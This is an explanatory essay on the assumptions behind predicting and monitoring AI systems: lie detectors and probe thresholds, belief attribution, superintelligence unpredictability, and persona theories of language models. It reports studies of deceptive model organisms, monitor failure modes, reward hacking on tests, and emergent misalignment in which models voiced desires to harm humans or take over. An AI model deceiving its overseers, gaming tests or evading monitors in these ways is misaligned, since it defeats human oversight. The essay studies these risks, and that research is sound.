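# What predicting or monitoring an unfamiliar AI has to assume about its goals and its thinking

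## What is assumed when someone predicts or monitors an AI?

Predicting what an artificial intelligence (AI) system will do means saying so beforehand. Monitoring it means checking what it writes and does, or the computation behind that, and raising an alarm at signs of trouble. Engineers who predict or monitor the behaviour of bridges and power stations can consult the design drawings. Developers of a modern AI model instead train it on enormous amounts of data, which produces a huge set of numbers that researchers can interpret only in part. People fill in the rest with assumptions about what the system wants, how it thinks and what kind of thing it is. Some of these assumptions rest on evidence and others on habits carried over from dealing with people, and it can be hard to tell which are which.

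### A lie detector

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study done at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested four monitors that search a chatbot's answers for lies. It used a common definition of lying, which is making a false statement while believing it to be false. A fact-checker can establish that a statement is false, but not whether the model believes it. Anyone who builds such a monitor assumes that the model has beliefs, that it can assert what it disbelieves, and that doing so leaves a sign that honest error, fiction and confusion do not leave.

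Detecting an AI's lies requires assumptions about what it believes. Suppose a developer trains a language model to say that the sky is green. Cooney and colleagues point out that the model may still believe otherwise, in which case it is lying. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or it may have learned a conditioned reflex that links the question to the answer without registering the answer as false. The model's output is the same in all three cases. They surveyed seven families of "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave in order to study them, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were nominally lying about. Earlier studies that counted these models' statements as lies may therefore have wrongly faulted detectors for missing them.

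One of the organisms they trained themselves fits the definition better, because it acted on a belief that it elsewhere denied having. It translated a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French with feminine endings, and its written reasoning said this was because the user was female. When the user asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender.

*Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and deception, puts much the same idea in symbols. Let T be a transcript, r the model's final answer in it, and C everything before r. T contains a knowing falsehood for the model M if r asserts some statement s for which

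Bel_M(¬s | C),

that is, M believes in context C that s is false. The notation is exact except at Bel, and *Telling FIBS* grants that it is difficult to say in general whether a model believes something. The workaround is to stick to favourable cases. Either the context has clear evidence on the point, such as the result of a tool the model has just used, or the fact is so well known that it hardly matters which model is answering. Sensible enough, but it confines the method largely to cases where a human reader could already have said what the model ought to believe.

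Researchers also disagree about whether "belief" is the right word. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, relies on the consistency of models' answers to related questions, which increases as models get larger. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out conditions an internal state must meet to count as a belief, and leaves open that language models may have no such states.

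Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the dispute into a prediction problem. They worked in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and guessing the results of social science experiments. In each they took 500 cases and put 16 differently worded questions about every case to a range of models. Some questions asked for a probability, some for a decision, and some offered a bet at stated odds. They then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, stood behind all 16 answers as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision j they wrote

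logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

The more strongly the model believes, the more likely it is to act. Each question has its own cut-off and its own sharpness, which is how steeply that likelihood rises near the cut-off. If z, the strength of belief estimated from some of the answers, predicts the other answers, then attributing a belief to the model helps explain how it answers. For highly capable models, predictions from z put the withheld answers in the right order in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons, while weaker models scored much lower.

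That is decent support for attributing beliefs to strong current models, at least on yes-or-no questions of this type. But a model could hold a belief in Smolin and Wilder's sense and contradict it without leaving a sign that a monitor's builder would recognise.

### Goals, cognition and form

The assumptions behind predicting or monitoring an AI fall into three kinds. Assumptions about goals concern what the system is trying to achieve. Assumptions about cognition concern how it reasons and represents the world, including its beliefs and the traces they leave. Assumptions about form concern what counts as the system and where it is.

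Assumptions about an AI's form are the easiest to overlook, because a chatbot seems to be one speaker. But a developer can run many copies of one model at once, each with its own conversation, and any copy can take on a character. Smolin and Wilder ask whether beliefs belong to the base model, to one running copy together with its conversation, or to the model while it inhabits a persona. To make the question precise, they let a model reason for a while, split it into separate continuations and compared the beliefs they drew from each. Beliefs shifted meaningfully during reasoning, so what one copy believes will sometimes differ from what "the model" believes. Role-play makes this worse. If a model playing a flat-earther says that the earth is flat, whether the speaker believes it depends on whether the speaker is the model or the character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports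 that several detectors often fail on personas like this, whose views contradict the facts.

Eric Drexler, who has long argued for other ways of organising AI, objects to the assumption, common in AI safety, that every sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal, with one viewpoint and one sequence of actions. Evolution made animals that way because each had to survive and reproduce as a unit. AI systems could be like that, but they don't have to be. Drexler adds that the "rational agent" of economics and decision theory is not a neutral alternative, since its inventors meant it as an idealised human actor. This is a fair point, and easy to forget when a theory represents that actor only as a utility function.

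Building the lie detector requires assumptions about the AI's goals, even though they seem irrelevant because motive doesn't affect whether a statement is a lie.

### The parts of a monitor

A monitor of this kind measures some property and raises an alarm when the measurement exceeds a threshold. The property and the threshold together make up the detection criterion. The monitor also has a set of reference cases, which show what the measurement looks like when things are normal and when there is trouble.

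Builders can measure the answer, the chain of thought (the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers), or the activations (the numbers the network computes internally). For activations, they usually train a probe, a small classifier that detects one chosen property from those numbers. Each option assumes something about cognition. Reading the chain of thought assumes that the reasoning that matters appears in that text. Using a probe assumes that lying leaves a similar trace in the activations from one lie to the next. Both also assume something about form, because somebody has decided which model, and which stretch of its activity, to record.

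Choosing reference cases for a monitor involves assumptions about an AI's goals. For one test set, Cooney and colleagues took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and treated the correct answer as evidence of belief. They paired the questions with 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that induce lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction, which gave about 5,000 samples. Such a list covers only the motives that people thought of, so the monitor may or may not work on a system that misleads for some other reason. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has real examples of the highly capable, misaligned models that matter most.

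The choice of threshold can greatly affect how many lies a monitor catches. Lowering it reduces misses, the cases the monitor should have flagged and did not, but causes more false alarms. Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means 10,000 alarms for every million honest answers. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96 per cent of lies at that rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it the probe caught only 73.2 per cent.

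Setting the alarm threshold involves all three kinds of assumption. Basing it on one set of honest answers assumes that later honest answers will score similarly, which is an assumption about cognition. Counting alarms per answer assumes that a single answer is the right unit, which is an assumption about form. How many misses are tolerable depends on the goals the system might have, since fewer are tolerable if it might be concealing a plan than if it might only be flattering someone.

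### The space of possible minds

People who do not choose these assumptions deliberately tend to assume that an AI's goals and thinking are like a human's. That is a narrow choice within the range of minds that the British philosopher Aaron Sloman described in his 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) starts from that paper and surveys ways to classify minds. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) explains that the space includes every biological mind on earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but did not, and every AI that people might build.

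Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, turned the idea into a warning in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008). The draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) begins by explaining why humans are so alike. If a complex organ needs ten genes, and each gene occurs independently in half the population, then only (1/2)^10 of the population, or 1 in 1,024 members, has the whole organ. Natural selection can therefore build complex machinery only from genes that nearly everyone shares, so human minds share the same basic machinery. LessWrong's *Mind design space* lists anger, sadness, eyesight and a language among the things one can safely presume about a random stranger. AI designs have no shared gene pool to keep them similar, and Yudkowsky wrote that two of them could differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia.

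Anthropomorphism means explaining or predicting a non-human system as if it had a human mind. According to Yudkowsky, people do this because their ancestors could predict every powerful intelligence they met by imagining themselves in its place. People do it even when they consciously believe that the system isn't like a human. Yudkowsky describes a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil, whose subjects firmly professed that God can be in many places and attend to many things at once. When they retold stories about God, however, they described someone in one place doing one thing after another. Another group heard the same stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer with sensors over every square centimetre of the earth. They also treated it as strongly human-like, though less so than the other subjects had treated God.

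Yudkowsky concludes that the space of possible minds is so large that it rules out anthropomorphism as a way of reasoning. Dacey, writing about animals in *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias*, more cautiously describes it as an unconscious shortcut that probably errs often but not always, and argues that only testing shows where. Dacey's view fits present systems better, because we can infer little from the size of the space about which part of it developers actually reach, and language models learn mostly from human writing. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) look for what is least human in these models in *Xeno-Interpretability*, but they still expect a substantial overlap with human categories because of this training on human writing. They also describe a proposal by Marks, Lindsey and Olah that early training teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training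 selects one, the Assistant, whose psychology is roughly human. On a rival view, the underlying model is itself an agent that merely acts the part of the Assistant. If so, human psychology could describe the Assistant well but the underlying agent poorly.

Anyone who predicts or monitors an AI has to know or assume something about that particular system. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program even multiplies two numbers correctly, a result Yudkowsky cites from Rice (1953). Engineers make chips that multiply reliably because they use only designs they understand. The worry is that people will rely on assumptions about an AI that nobody has checked.

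### What "alien" can mean

Writers often call AI alien, but they mean different things by it. Sometimes they mean that its abilities are uneven. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many goals and environments, and any way of weighting them would be arbitrary, so they deny that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. They call human-like intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", meaning that AI is superhuman at some tasks, poor at others, and can show real insight in a field while also making errors there that few people would make.

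They also distinguish outward from inward familiarity. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts as people do in tasks that take intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. Their example is the image classifier, a program that names what is in a picture. Changes too slight for a person to see can make it give an absurd answer, which critics took as proof that it had understood nothing. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that humans cannot see. The classifier had matched human answers on most pictures by using a different mechanism.

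When people fail at something easy, we usually infer that they can't do something harder. That inference is unreliable for AI systems. Neither a strange blunder nor one excellent score shows how capable a system is overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue mostly from how differently AI systems are built, and some of the weaknesses they mention, such as unreliable reading of everyday scenes, may not last. Better performance would make the systems' behavior more familiar, but it would not by itself make their internal workings more familiar, and a monitor tuned to human-looking signs depends on those workings.

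"Alien" can also refer to goals. A system may have a goal that no person would have, even though anyone could describe it in a sentence. The word can also refer to ideas that humans were unlikely to reach. Pierucci and colleagues take this sense from Artiles and colleagues, who look for scientifically coherent research directions that existing communities would probably not come up with. Scientists can follow and test such an idea once someone has written it down. In the strongest sense, which is the one Pierucci and colleagues are interested in, "alien" refers to concepts that humans cannot adequately form.

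An AI can be unfamiliar in one of these senses and not in others. A chess program has very uneven abilities but a simple goal. A system with ordinary skills could pursue a bizarre goal, and a proof can take a route no mathematician would have tried and still be readable line by line. The senses also cause different problems for monitoring. Uneven abilities lead people to misjudge which tasks a system is too weak at to need monitoring. Unfamiliar goals and unlikely ideas are both missing from the reference cases, although a reviewer who later meets an unlikely idea can still understand it. Concepts that humans lack cause a problem earlier, when people choose what to measure. Monitors, as Pierucci and colleagues observe, rely on categories that people can specify, such as deception or power seeking, and people cannot specify a distinction they are unable to draw.

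## How can anyone predict a mind smarter than their own?

A weak chess player knows the pieces, the rules and the aim of the game, but still cannot predict what a much stronger player will do next. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play those moves at another board and do as well as Deep Blue. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, points out that Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they built a machine that played better than they did.

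The idea is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. He once tried to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

But Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win, and they had good reason to think it often would. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of a smarter agent's next action but fairly sure of the outcome it will reach.

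### Predicting the winner without the moves

Chess ratings put numbers on the second half. In the Elo system a win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. A player rated d points above the opponent has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. With a gap of 400 points, the formula gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so the stronger player should score about 91 points over a hundred games. With a gap of 800, it gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The formula uses only the difference in ratings and doesn't predict any moves.

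Someone who is sure of a chess game's result is still uncertain about the next move. White has 20 legal first moves, and an observer with no idea which will be played can give each a 5 per cent chance. Regan improves on this in *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* by calculating a move's probability from its value compared with the alternatives and from the player's rating. But a chess computer supplies the values, so the forecaster relies on a strong player's judgement and still gets only a list of probabilities.

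In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky, a bad chess player, admits that he would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G, namely whichever move looked best to Yudkowsky himself. His belief that Kasparov is the better player changes only his forecast of how the game ends. He expects the final position to be one of the very many in which Kasparov has won.

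### A strong player and a random one

A random player's moves are also unpredictable, but nobody expects it to win. Arbital makes the comparison exact with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. In each position, an observer writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The observer then has the same expectations of both programs for any single move, but very different expectations for the whole game, because RandomBlue's choices are based only on the observer's guesses.

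What a surprising move tells the observer also depends on which program made it. Suppose the observer gave a move a 2 per cent chance and the program makes it. If the program is RandomBlue, it has randomly picked a move that the observer had reason to think poor, so the observer's prospects improve. If it is Deep Blue, it made the move because its calculations rated it above every alternative, including those the observer liked best. The observer has then probably overlooked something and should expect to do worse than before.

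In a LessWrong thread on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader objected that coins behave the same way, though they aren't intelligent. Nobody can predict a single toss, but ten thousand tosses will almost certainly give between 48 and 52 per cent heads. A commenter under the original essay answered a similar worry about pinball machines. Someone who knows the chance of the ball bouncing left or right at each point can work out that it will reach the bottom. A list of the chances of each of Kasparov's moves doesn't give the result of his game in the same way, because the result depends on how the moves fit together, and only a player of his strength could put that into the list.

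This is possible only because people cannot calculate very far. The rules of chess settle what follows from every sequence of moves, but no human can work through them all. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, explains that standard decision theory has trouble here because it assumes "logical omniscience", meaning that a reasoner has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what it knows. Such a reasoner would know what an agent will do just from knowing that it will act rationally. Researchers have some formal models of trusting an agent without predicting its actions, but these cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that stop at a good enough result.

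### What the forecast depends on

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. To be confident, he must know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough. In general, predicting an outcome this way requires a known goal, enough competence, and a domain where competence determines the result.

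Without knowing a player's goal, we can't tell which outcome their skill makes more likely. The Elo formula assumes that both players want to win. If a father rated 800 points above his daughter is trying to let her win, his skill makes his defeat more likely, because he is better at arranging it. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they wrote the procedure it used to compare positions. This is where the chess example differs most from a present-day AI, whose developers chose the training but have to find out what goals, if any, it produced.

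An AI's having the right goal gives little assurance if it lacks the competence to achieve it, just as a well-meaning friend who gets lost won't get you to the airport. Competence is also hard to establish, because a rating is an average over the situations tested. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives a position that the chess program Stockfish gets wrong, even though it is far stronger than any human. White has extra pieces that are useless, and Black can hold the draw by moving the king back and forth. A person can see this quickly, but Stockfish evaluates the position as clearly winning for White, so someone who relied on its general strength would predict the wrong result.

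Outside games there is usually no rating at all. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) looks at whether an AI agent can supply the missing estimate for itself. The quantity is

P(IS) = P(agent_M succeeds on t | 𝓘),

the probability that an agent built on model M completes task t, given the information 𝓘. That information might be only the description of a software bug, or the half-finished work, or the proposed repair. The estimate concerns a whole chain of edits, commands and tests, so it is a forecast of an outcome in the sense used here. As the title announces, the agents were overconfident.

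A smarter mind may have little or no advantage in two kinds of domain. In the first, chance matters more than skill. If Kasparov and a beginner bet on coin tosses, Kasparov's higher rating doesn't help him. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on the limits of what intelligence can do, extends this to chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow until prediction fails. Planning depends on prediction, so a better mind gains less there, although it may still predict the statistics of the motion. In the second kind, the domain is too simple for extra intelligence to help. The best play in noughts and crosses is common knowledge, so a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basics. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that the game is this simple only while the players can act solely on the board. An AI that could reach the internet might offer a bystander twenty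 thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

We need evidence to know how far competence decides the result in a business, an election or a war, and nobody has an Elo formula for them. Chess inspires confidence partly because it is an unusually favourable case.

### Surprises from weaker agents

An agent is "cognitively uncontainable" for people if they cannot think of all the strategies it might use. This is usually because the agent is smarter than they are, but Arbital notes that an AI that is less competent overall can also surprise people by searching part of a large space of options that they find hard to search. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about programs doing surprising things are of this kind. An observer therefore can infer little about a system's intelligence from an odd solution, and supervisors cannot assume they will foresee what a system does just because it is weaker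 than they are.

In the strong form of uncontainability, people would not recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it beforehand. Arbital's example is a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand channelling river water past the walls, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because its design relies on physics that nobody had yet discovered. This is a worse problem than ordinary surprise for a monitor that reads an AI's plans, because a plan can look pointless even when the monitor can read all of it.

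How common such strategies are has to be judged domain by domain. A domain that is rich and partly unknown, such as human psychology, leaves a lot of room for them. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth, and it would be a coincidence if the present generation were the first with nothing fundamental left to learn. But some domains are well understood. Chemists know enough to say that no intelligence will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. The range of possible surprises is therefore probably wider in persuasion than in chemistry.

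### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, goes further and offers a proof that people cannot predict a superintelligence. By unpredictability he means that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
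2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. Whoever can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

The argument resembles the one about Deep Blue, and how much it proves depends on how one reads the first step. If that step supposes that a person can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, disproving it shows only that there is at least one the person can't predict. The person might still predict most of them, and the rest might not be dangerous. A superintelligence asked for the sum of two and two will presumably say four. Yampolskiy doesn't claim otherwise, and he grants that statistical prediction can do better than chance and that people can often predict a system's overall behaviour without predicting its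 intermediate steps.

Steps 2 and 3 are weaker than they look. Predicting a choice between given options is easier than thinking of the options. A student who could not have written either of two proofs can still spot a mistake in one and predict that a great mathematician will accept the other. Matching someone's decisions also doesn't always show equal intelligence, since a person with a second copy of Deep Blue could use it to predict every move of the first. One could reply that the person and the copy together do play as well as Deep Blue. That saves the argument for chess, but it changes the conclusion to the claim that people cannot predict a smarter system unaided. It leaves open whether they can do so with good enough tools.

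Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, the result that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program behaves in a given way. A particular program may still be easy to predict, as with the chips that multiply reliably. The theorem also applies to all programs, most of which are not intelligent, so it cannot explain why intelligence in particular is hard to predict. It does not rule out a proof about one particular AI, but developers who can interpret only part of a trained network are in a poor position to give one.

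He makes a similar argument from Stephen Wolfram's "computational irreducibility", the idea that the only way to learn what some complex processes will do is to run them step by step. But his own survey of the literature includes a counterexample. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some simple simulated systems of this kind became predictable when described more coarsely, without the small details, much as a chess game's winner can be predictable when its moves are not.

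### A definition of monitorability

Five years later Yampolskiy extended the argument from prediction to monitoring. An AI system A has a set of possible inputs I and a set of possible outputs O, and among the outputs is a set U of potential advanced capabilities. In Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, the monitorability of A is the ability to predict accurately, for any input, which of those capabilities will appear:

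M(A): I → P(U).

P(U) is the power set of U, the set of all its subsets, including the empty one. Three capabilities give 2³ = 8 possible answers to each input, from "none" to "all three", and twenty give 1,048,576. Twenty yes-or-no judgements are enough to pick out one of these answers, so the number alone shows little about how hard the task is, though Yampolskiy uses the power set to illustrate the difficulty.

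The definition is demanding in other ways. The monitor must predict a capability before it appears, whereas a lie detector judges an answer the model has already given. High monitorability also requires accuracy on every input, so a monitor could catch nearly everything without contradicting Yampolskiy's conclusion that nobody can *perfectly* monitor an advanced AI. He lists safety criteria among the ingredients of the definition but leaves them out of the mapping, so the monitor has to predict harmless capabilities as well as harmful ones.

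The paper adds to the 2019 proof a list of separate reasons for pessimism, several of which do not depend on the AI being smarter than people. Computers act faster than people can react. If a system uses databases, networks or other AIs as part of its thinking, it becomes unclear where the system ends and what the monitor should cover. The best reason concerns capabilities that nobody has thought of, and I think it is also a problem for the formula itself.

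Ganguli and colleagues, whom Yampolskiy quotes, observe that a developer may discover a capability only when some input happens to bring it out. The formula takes the set U as given, and a capability missing from U cannot appear in any subset of U.

Yampolskiy's further claim that more advanced agents can monitor less advanced ones, but never the reverse, is too strong. A chess arbiter who plays badly can still see that a grandmaster has made an illegal move or run out of time, because those checks need only the rules. But the arbiter could not tell whether a legal but losing move was a blunder or deliberate. The claim is plausible when detection requires judging the quality or purpose of an action, and much less plausible when it doesn't. Yampolskiy still recommends partial measures, including complete logs, adversarial testing and AI systems that monitor one another, and expects them to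 make advanced AI somewhat safer.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the split between outcomes and steps in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book on the dangers of AI that surpasses humans. They call predictions of outcomes "easy calls" and predictions of steps "hard calls". According to Adler's review of the book, the hard calls include when superintelligence will arrive, which technical route will lead to it and what steps it would take against people. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two of the book's examples of easy calls: a person who buys a lottery ticket will not win, and an ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can say where each molecule will go.

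The book's online supplement uses the chess engine Stockfish to apply this to AI. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict its exact actions, and the easier it is to predict that it will reach the outcome it is steering toward. Accordingly, *Resources for Part II* explains that their story of human extinction is not a forecast, because a chain of plausible steps soon becomes improbable. If each of ten steps has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent.

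An ice cube melts because almost every way its molecules can move leads to melted ice, and a lottery player loses because almost every ticket loses. As with coin tosses, we can make these forecasts from the share of possibilities that lead to each outcome, without assuming a goal. Stockfish wins because it selects winning moves, even though most sequences of legal moves would not win. To predict that it will win, we have to assume that winning is its goal.

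This matters for the book's one easy call about AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the call is that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it. This doesn't follow from the AI's competence alone. One must also assume that most of the goals it might have would lead to that result. Lawfare's review objects that the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals, whether an AI with other goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The first concerns the AI's goals, and the second concerns its competence and the domain. Only someone who has already answered these questions can treat the outcome as an easy call.

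### Success at an unknown goal

"It will get what it wants" is a poor forecast when nobody knows what it wants. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another part of the supplement, has the example of two generals on opposite sides of a war. They may be equally skilled, and their skill does not tell anyone which city they are trying to take. The loss can be put in a formula. Let X be some outcome and g range over the goals the system might have. Then

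P(X) = Σ_g P(g) · P(X | g).

As the system becomes more competent, the probability of X given its goal, P(X | g), moves towards 1 for goals that require X and towards 0 for goals that require avoiding X. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the father playing chess with his daughter is trying to win, and a 30 per cent chance that he is trying to lose, which he can always manage, then with an 800-point rating advantage his expected score is 0.7 × 0.99, or about 0.69. More skill can raise it to at most 0.70. The uncertainty that then remains is all about his goal, and only evidence about his goal can reduce it.

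If an AI's goals are indifferent to X, we can't predict X from the AI's competence. Someone who plays Stockfish hoping only to capture a few pawns may well succeed, because Stockfish protects its pawns only as far as that helps it win.

Knowing that a system is competent is useful even when its goal is unknown. If it came to a direct contest, the system would probably win, which is a reason not to rely on beating it. Knowing that it is competent also helps a forecaster predict what it will believe. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that good predictors converge on the same predictions because there is only one reality to predict. Two AIs trained to predict what a webcam will show of the sky will both expect blue or grey and never plaid, whatever their other purposes. A forecaster can therefore expect a capable AI to hold accurate beliefs about matters it has had reason and opportunity to learn,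 but can't assume it will report them.

Observers can also recognise competence in the means an agent uses. In an example from Arbital, people find a huge alien machine without knowing its purpose. They could still recognise metal pipes as a way to hold a shape, and superconducting cables as an efficient way to move electricity. From these they could infer that somebody designed the machine well and that it needed power, whatever it was for. This idea underlies instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share some intermediate goals.

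## What can be said about an AI's goals before it is studied?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an AI's intelligence doesn't determine what it wants. According to his "orthogonality thesis", almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. For example, a brilliant AI could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island.

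The thesis concerns what is logically possible and doesn't imply that every goal is equally likely. Bostrom thinks people can still predict a good deal by asking what goal the designers tried to give the system, what motives it inherited from humans, or which intermediate goals would help it whatever its final goal.

### What the designers intended

If designers can build an agent that stably pursues the goal they choose, then anyone who knows who they are and what goal they want it to have can predict something about the agent before it exists. But Bostrom notes that giving an agent a chosen goal could be hard even for people who know how to make it intelligent.

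Developers train a language model by scoring its responses to inputs, rather than by writing a goal into it. An algorithm slightly adjusts the network's numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely. After many repetitions, the model produces the kind of outputs that scored well, but this process does not determine which internal arrangement produces them. A model trained on answers that people rated highly might have the goal of helping people, the goal of getting high ratings, or a large set of habits with no goal behind them.

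*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a trained model can differ systematically from what its developers wanted. The training objective may differ from their intention, or the model's average behaviour may differ from the training objective. Suppose developers want working software and score a model by whether its code passes automated tests. If the model learns to pass the tests without making the software work, it has learned the objective perfectly, but the objective was wrong. If it prefers short programs even when they fail the tests, it hasn't learned the objective. More thorough training may fix the second problem but will not fix the first.

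Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behavior far outside that task. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses experiments in which Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The models then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world. When other researchers reworded the training requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the models learned to write essentially the same code but did not become broadly hostile. Knowing which outputs developers rewarded is therefore not enough to predict the goals a model has learned.

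The designers' intentions are still evidence about an AI's goals. Chatbots that developers train to be helpful usually are. But predictions based on those intentions are less reliable in situations that training did not cover, where a forecaster most needs them.

### What a model learns from human writing

Bostrom's discussion of inheritance was about a digital copy of a human brain, which might keep the motives of the person it came from. He warned that the copying, or later improvements to the copy, could corrupt those motives. Language models are trained on human writing rather than copied from a brain, so predicting their motives from ours assumes that they learn something like human motives from the text and that these survive later training.

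The best-developed case for this is Marks and colleagues' persona selection model. In the first phase of training, a model learns to predict how documents continue. In one of their examples, a story, Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. In the second phase, developers train the model on conversations between a user and the Assistant, which is the one character this training selects and refines. Marks and colleagues attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, much as a reader attributes them to David, but they are more hesitant to attribute any to the network that produces it.

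This gives a way to predict the effects of training. For each training example, one asks what sort of character would give that output in response to that input, and expects the Assistant to become more like that character. This would explain the results on insecure code, since someone who adds security holes unasked is probably malicious or careless, while someone who adds them on request is just being helpful. Marks and colleagues compare a child praised for bullying with a child praised for playing a bully in the school play. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds later gave the number of US states as 38, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century.

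Some of the evidence comes from behaviour that developers had no evident reason to train. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips. Bostrom used paperclips in 2012 to illustrate how inhuman an AI's goals could be. They are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, so the model had apparently picked up even this goal from human writing.

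Researchers have also studied activations inside the networks. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's activations that grew stronger when narrow training made the model broadly misaligned. Artificially strengthening the pattern increased the bad behaviour, and weakening it reduced the behaviour. The same pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in the text used for the first phase of training, so the model seems to have moved towards a kind of character it had already learned. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the activations that tracks how Assistant-like a model's behaviour is, and this direction exists before the second phase of training begins.

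The internal evidence may make the theory look better supported than it is. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that what a model learned from human text may be easier to interpret than what it learned later, in which case researchers will mostly find the former.

Another difficulty is how the theory explains behaviour that isn't human-like. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, began its answer by denying it, and then apologised. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the network's limited ability to portray the Assistant, much as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write a chemist who gets it wrong. That is plausible for arithmetic. But if human-like behaviour always counts as the character and anything else as a poor portrayal, no behaviour could refute the theory. They do say that text with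 some purpose other than portraying the character would count against it, as when an author hides messages to readers in the digits that appear in a story.

The theory matters for monitoring because, if it is right, dangerous behaviour will come from recognisable traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and examples of human deception will help people build detectors for an AI's deception.

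### The actor behind the character

On the rival view, the network is an agent that plays the Assistant for its own ends. Marks and colleagues call this the "masked shoggoth", after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. At the opposite extreme is the view that the network is like an operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own. Both views predict the same friendly conversation on an ordinary day. Their predictions differ only when the network's supposed goals conflict with what the Assistant would do, and someone who doesn't know those goals can't say when that will be.

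Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the character explains. The essay *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* applies their theory to three common alignment techniques and finds that what each technique achieves depends on how much the character explains.

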